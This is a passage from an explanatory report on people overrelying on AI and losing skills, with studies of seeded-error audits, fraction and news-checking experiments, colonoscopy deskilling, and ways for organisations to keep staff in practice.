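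These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict who is overrelying. People might have pasted heavily because of the time limit or low motivation. On the summary and the trip plan, Liu and colleagues scored people only on the errors they kept, so someone who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would have scored perfectly. The signs may partly reflect general suspicion of the chatbot rather than skill at spotting its errors.

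An office could use such signs to choose which work to audit first, but should not treat them as a score. Pasting a correct answer unchanged is not a mistake, and staff who learned that the software checked for edits could easily change a few words.

### Easy errors and missing answers

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones, which would make reviewers look better than they are. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images from an airport. In about one in six images, the false threat stood out because it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. The overall effect was small. Without the odd angles, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of false threats instead of 11.7%.

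Simple images made a bigger difference. When the researchers left them out, detection was about 10 percentage points lower. The software often put threats among a few loose items in a tray, while a real attacker would probably hide a bomb in a crowded bag. An office could make the same mistake by planting its errors in short, tidy memos.

An organization can make the errors it plants in a memo more realistic by copying ones that got past a reviewer, and by asking a colleague who doesn't know where they are whether anything looks out of place. Occasional audits can then show whether reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. Until audits show that they do, it is safer to treat the catch rate for planted errors as optimistic. Comparing that rate over time is still useful if each round uses new errors of about the same difficulty.

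Audits and seeded errors both need a right answer to check against, but the review notes that the output of generative AI often has none. Two good lawyers may disagree about whether to settle a case, and a consultant's growth strategy may be one of several reasonable ones. An office can still test the parts that do have a right answer, such as the quoted law, the arithmetic and the conditions attached to a recommendation.

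For the rest, the office can ask two specialists to judge a sample without seeing each other's verdicts. When they agree, the office can use their verdict as the standard, though both could be wrong. When they disagree, it should leave the item out of the catch rate and report how many items it left out. If it leaves out a third of the sample, the rate covers only the easier two thirds of the work.

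## Keeping the skills that checking depends on

Reviewers may catch fewer of the errors planted to test them next year than this year if an AI has taken over the work that taught them to recognise errors. A lawyer who has drafted 200 leases knows what a notice clause normally says, so she notices an odd one that a colleague who has only ever approved an AI's drafts may miss.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", made the same point about plant operators, who still have to handle rare emergencies after automation takes away their daily practice. Suppose a lawyer handles 100 leases a year and an AI takes over the 95 ordinary ones. She still has to handle the five unusual leases, but with a twentieth of the practice she used to get.

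### How occasional use becomes dependence

A lawyer who asks an AI for one difficult clause loses very little. If she asks for every clause, she gets slower and less sure of herself when she works alone. The AI then saves her more effort than it did at first, so she uses it more. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation can be reasonable even though together they erode the skill.

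Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that unaided work comes to feel harder to people who are used to getting answers in seconds. These people also get fewer chances to discover what they can do alone.

The AI's mistakes ought to break the cycle, but they reduce her trust only if she notices them. If the AI is wrong in a share e of its answers, and she catches a share c of those errors, the error rate she sees is

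e × c

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors sees an error rate of 6%. If lack of practice lowers her catch rate to 30%, she sees 3%. The AI now seems to make half as many errors, although only her ability to catch them has changed.

The evidence covers separate parts of this cycle, mostly over short periods. Colombatto's participants asked for an AI plan more often when they had little confidence in their own planning, which fits the idea that weaker ability leads to heavier use. More studies examine whether use weakens ability, and their results can easily combine three different effects. People may lose a skill they had, they may never acquire it, or they may still have it and no longer try. People who have lost a skill need practice and those who never acquired it need teaching, but neither will do much for people who have stopped trying.

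### Ten minutes of help

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. They randomly gave some participants access to GPT-5, which already had the solutions, for the first 5 to 12 problems. Then they removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the answers.

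| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

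These results are weak evidence about skill loss, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. In the two fraction experiments, people who had used AI skipped more problems, which accounts for about half of the gap and suggests that some had stopped trying. The rest of the gap comes from their additional wrong answers, perhaps because the group without AI had just worked through about a dozen similar problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and there was no later test, so the effect may have worn off by the next day. A professional with a client waiting also has more reason to persist than a volunteer who can skip problems without penalty.

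Programmers offer a clearer case of never acquiring a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people with access to AI mastered less of an unfamiliar programming library. It also cites a study by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found no later loss of skill and no lasting benefit from AI help.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. The study also found that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a trainee by AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

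### A month of checking the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and then judged new ones alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

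Discussing an item with the chatbot made people about 21 percentage points more accurate on it. But on the new items they judged right afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both tests came after a chat. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any chat, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

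People seem to have recovered between sessions, which fits tiredness or a lapse in effort better than a lost skill. If they had lost the skill, they should have done about as badly at the start of a session as at the end. Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependency and fatigue as possible causes. The study had no group doing the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

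The decline in accuracy was almost entirely on fake items. If people had only become more trusting, they should also have recognised more of the real items, but their accuracy on those stayed about the same. So right after a chat, people seem to have been worse at telling real items from fake ones, though this is based on only a few items.

About a quarter of participants came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes. Rani and colleagues classed another fifth as becoming dependent on it. These categories are loose, since they use the same quotation from one participant as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

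### Doctors who sometimes worked without the AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen, which was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

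The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

During those three months, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the AI. Specialists this experienced are unlikely to lose a visual skill so quickly while still using it so often. Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which would be a lapse in effort.

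The AI may not have been the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025) also criticises this omission in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

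Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced, though not significantly. Both rates could have fallen because the patients or the pace of work changed, or because doctors were looking less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main measure, and the fall narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas held steady, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of the same size.

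A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
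| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate of 36.3% disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed, but their result does not rule out harm. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with a fall of about five points, close to the one in Poland.

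Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it.

### AI as a tutor

Trainees may even learn from an AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with an AI that marked polyps to three who had trained without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations, the group trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The group trained with AI also seems to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer. Each group had only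 three doctors, and they were not randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect the individual doctors rather than their training.

When an AI marks a spot on the screen, the trainee still has to look at it and can learn what a polyp looks like, but a chatbot that supplies a finished answer may leave the user nothing to practise. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) on two forms of chatbot help in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice than students without AI, but worse when they later worked on their own. A chatbot tutor designed to support learning largely removed this harm.

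Liu's second fraction experiment supports the same conclusion. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The hint users did no better than people without AI, who solved 77%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for hints may not have caused the difference between the two groups of AI users.

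In the news study, guiding questions from the chatbot correlated with better detection of fake items after the chat and slightly worse detection during it. This was one of many correlations the researchers examined, and it only just reached statistical significance.

### Ways to keep in practice

The simplest remedy is to do some of the work without AI, but this can harm the people the work is for. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, every 100 examinations done without AI for practice would leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas. Some studies of everyday practice found no benefit from AI, and if they are right, the harm would be smaller. Practice is safer when the work is on paper. A lawyer, for example, can redo an old case without AI and compare her answer with the known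 outcome, and the only drawback is the time it takes.

Working without the AI may also achieve little if people make less effort when it is off. The Polish doctors had plenty of unaided practice, and their detection rate still fell. An office could give people a reason to try by measuring some of their unaided work, for example by planting errors for them to find.

Another option is to attempt the task before asking the AI. This takes longer, and people may cling to a wrong first answer. The attempt probably has to involve some reasoning. Rani's participants judged every item before they discussed it and still showed no lasting improvement, although they might have done worse without that step. Before opening the AI's answer, a reviewer would get more practice from writing down the rule she thinks applies and the facts it depends on than from writing "probably fine".

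Asking for hints instead of answers has better experimental support, at least among students. It is slower, and people in a hurry can always ask for the full answer. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" and want developers to build AI that considers users' long-term abilities. Software can also encourage people to rely less on AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that feedback prompting people to think about their own understanding led them to hand less of the work to an AI.

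If AI now writes the drafts that juniors would once have written, juniors need another way to learn what errors look like. A senior colleague could mix AI drafts containing known mistakes with sound ones, ask juniors to check them, and show them what they missed straight after each attempt. Ordinary work rarely provides such feedback. The sound drafts matter because juniors who see only faulty ones may learn to reject everything. The exercise takes up the senior colleague's time, and the collection needs updating as AI models start to make different mistakes. The case for the exercise rests on reasoning and on the value of feedback in other kinds of training.

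An organisation can also rotate staff between work with AI and work without it. In the Norwegian study, which resembled a rotation, doctors returned to unaided work with no clear loss. But they were not rotating to preserve their skills, and the study had no comparison group that used AI throughout. Rotation also requires handovers, slows work for some clients and leaves people less time to specialise.

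Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet. An organisation that adopts any of these practices should therefore test its staff without the AI beforehand and again some months later.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Some skills aren't worth this effort. Few people regret losing the ability to do long division on paper, and they have better uses for the hours it would take to keep it up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few signs of deskilling from AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. It also notes that a person with an AI is often more capable than before, even if they are less capable without it.

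People's skill at checking may also be less useful than they think. The dermatologists in Chanda's study, for example, would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Preserving their judgement as it was would also preserve their needless rejections of the AI's answers.

An organisation can decide whether to keep a skill by asking whether people still need it to detect the AI's failures or to work when the AI is unavailable.

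| Skill | To detect the AI's failures? | To work without the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a list of references | No, software can check the format | No, the list can wait |
| Adding up a long column of figures | Only well enough to estimate the total | No, a spreadsheet will do |
| Knowing which conditions decide the tax on a company sale | Yes, or a missing condition goes unnoticed | Yes, when a client asks in a meeting |
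| Recognising a polyp | Yes, because the AI can miss one | Yes, whenever the AI is off |

Some skills fail this test but support others that pass it. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, though fractions seem like something to leave to a calculator. Similarly, a trainee accountant may need to prepare some accounts by hand before she can tell when an AI's version looks wrong, even if she never does so again.

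For a skill that passes, the remaining question is how much practice is worth paying for. Let n be how often people need the skill, g how much practice raises their chance of success each time, and L the loss when they fail. Practice is worthwhile if

n × g × L > cost of the practice

In the memo office, reviewers face 30 bad memos a month, and each one they miss costs a client $20,000. Suppose ten reviewers each practise for four hours a month at $100 an hour, which costs $4,000. If this keeps their catch rate one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be, it prevents an average loss of $6,000 a month. If the office used AI only for internal summaries, where a mistake might cost $50, the same practice would cost more than it saved.

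Not everyone has to keep every skill. A firm might let most of its staff forget how to calculate a pension by hand, as long as two specialists still can. But specialists retire, and training a replacement may take years, so the firm has to start well before it needs one.
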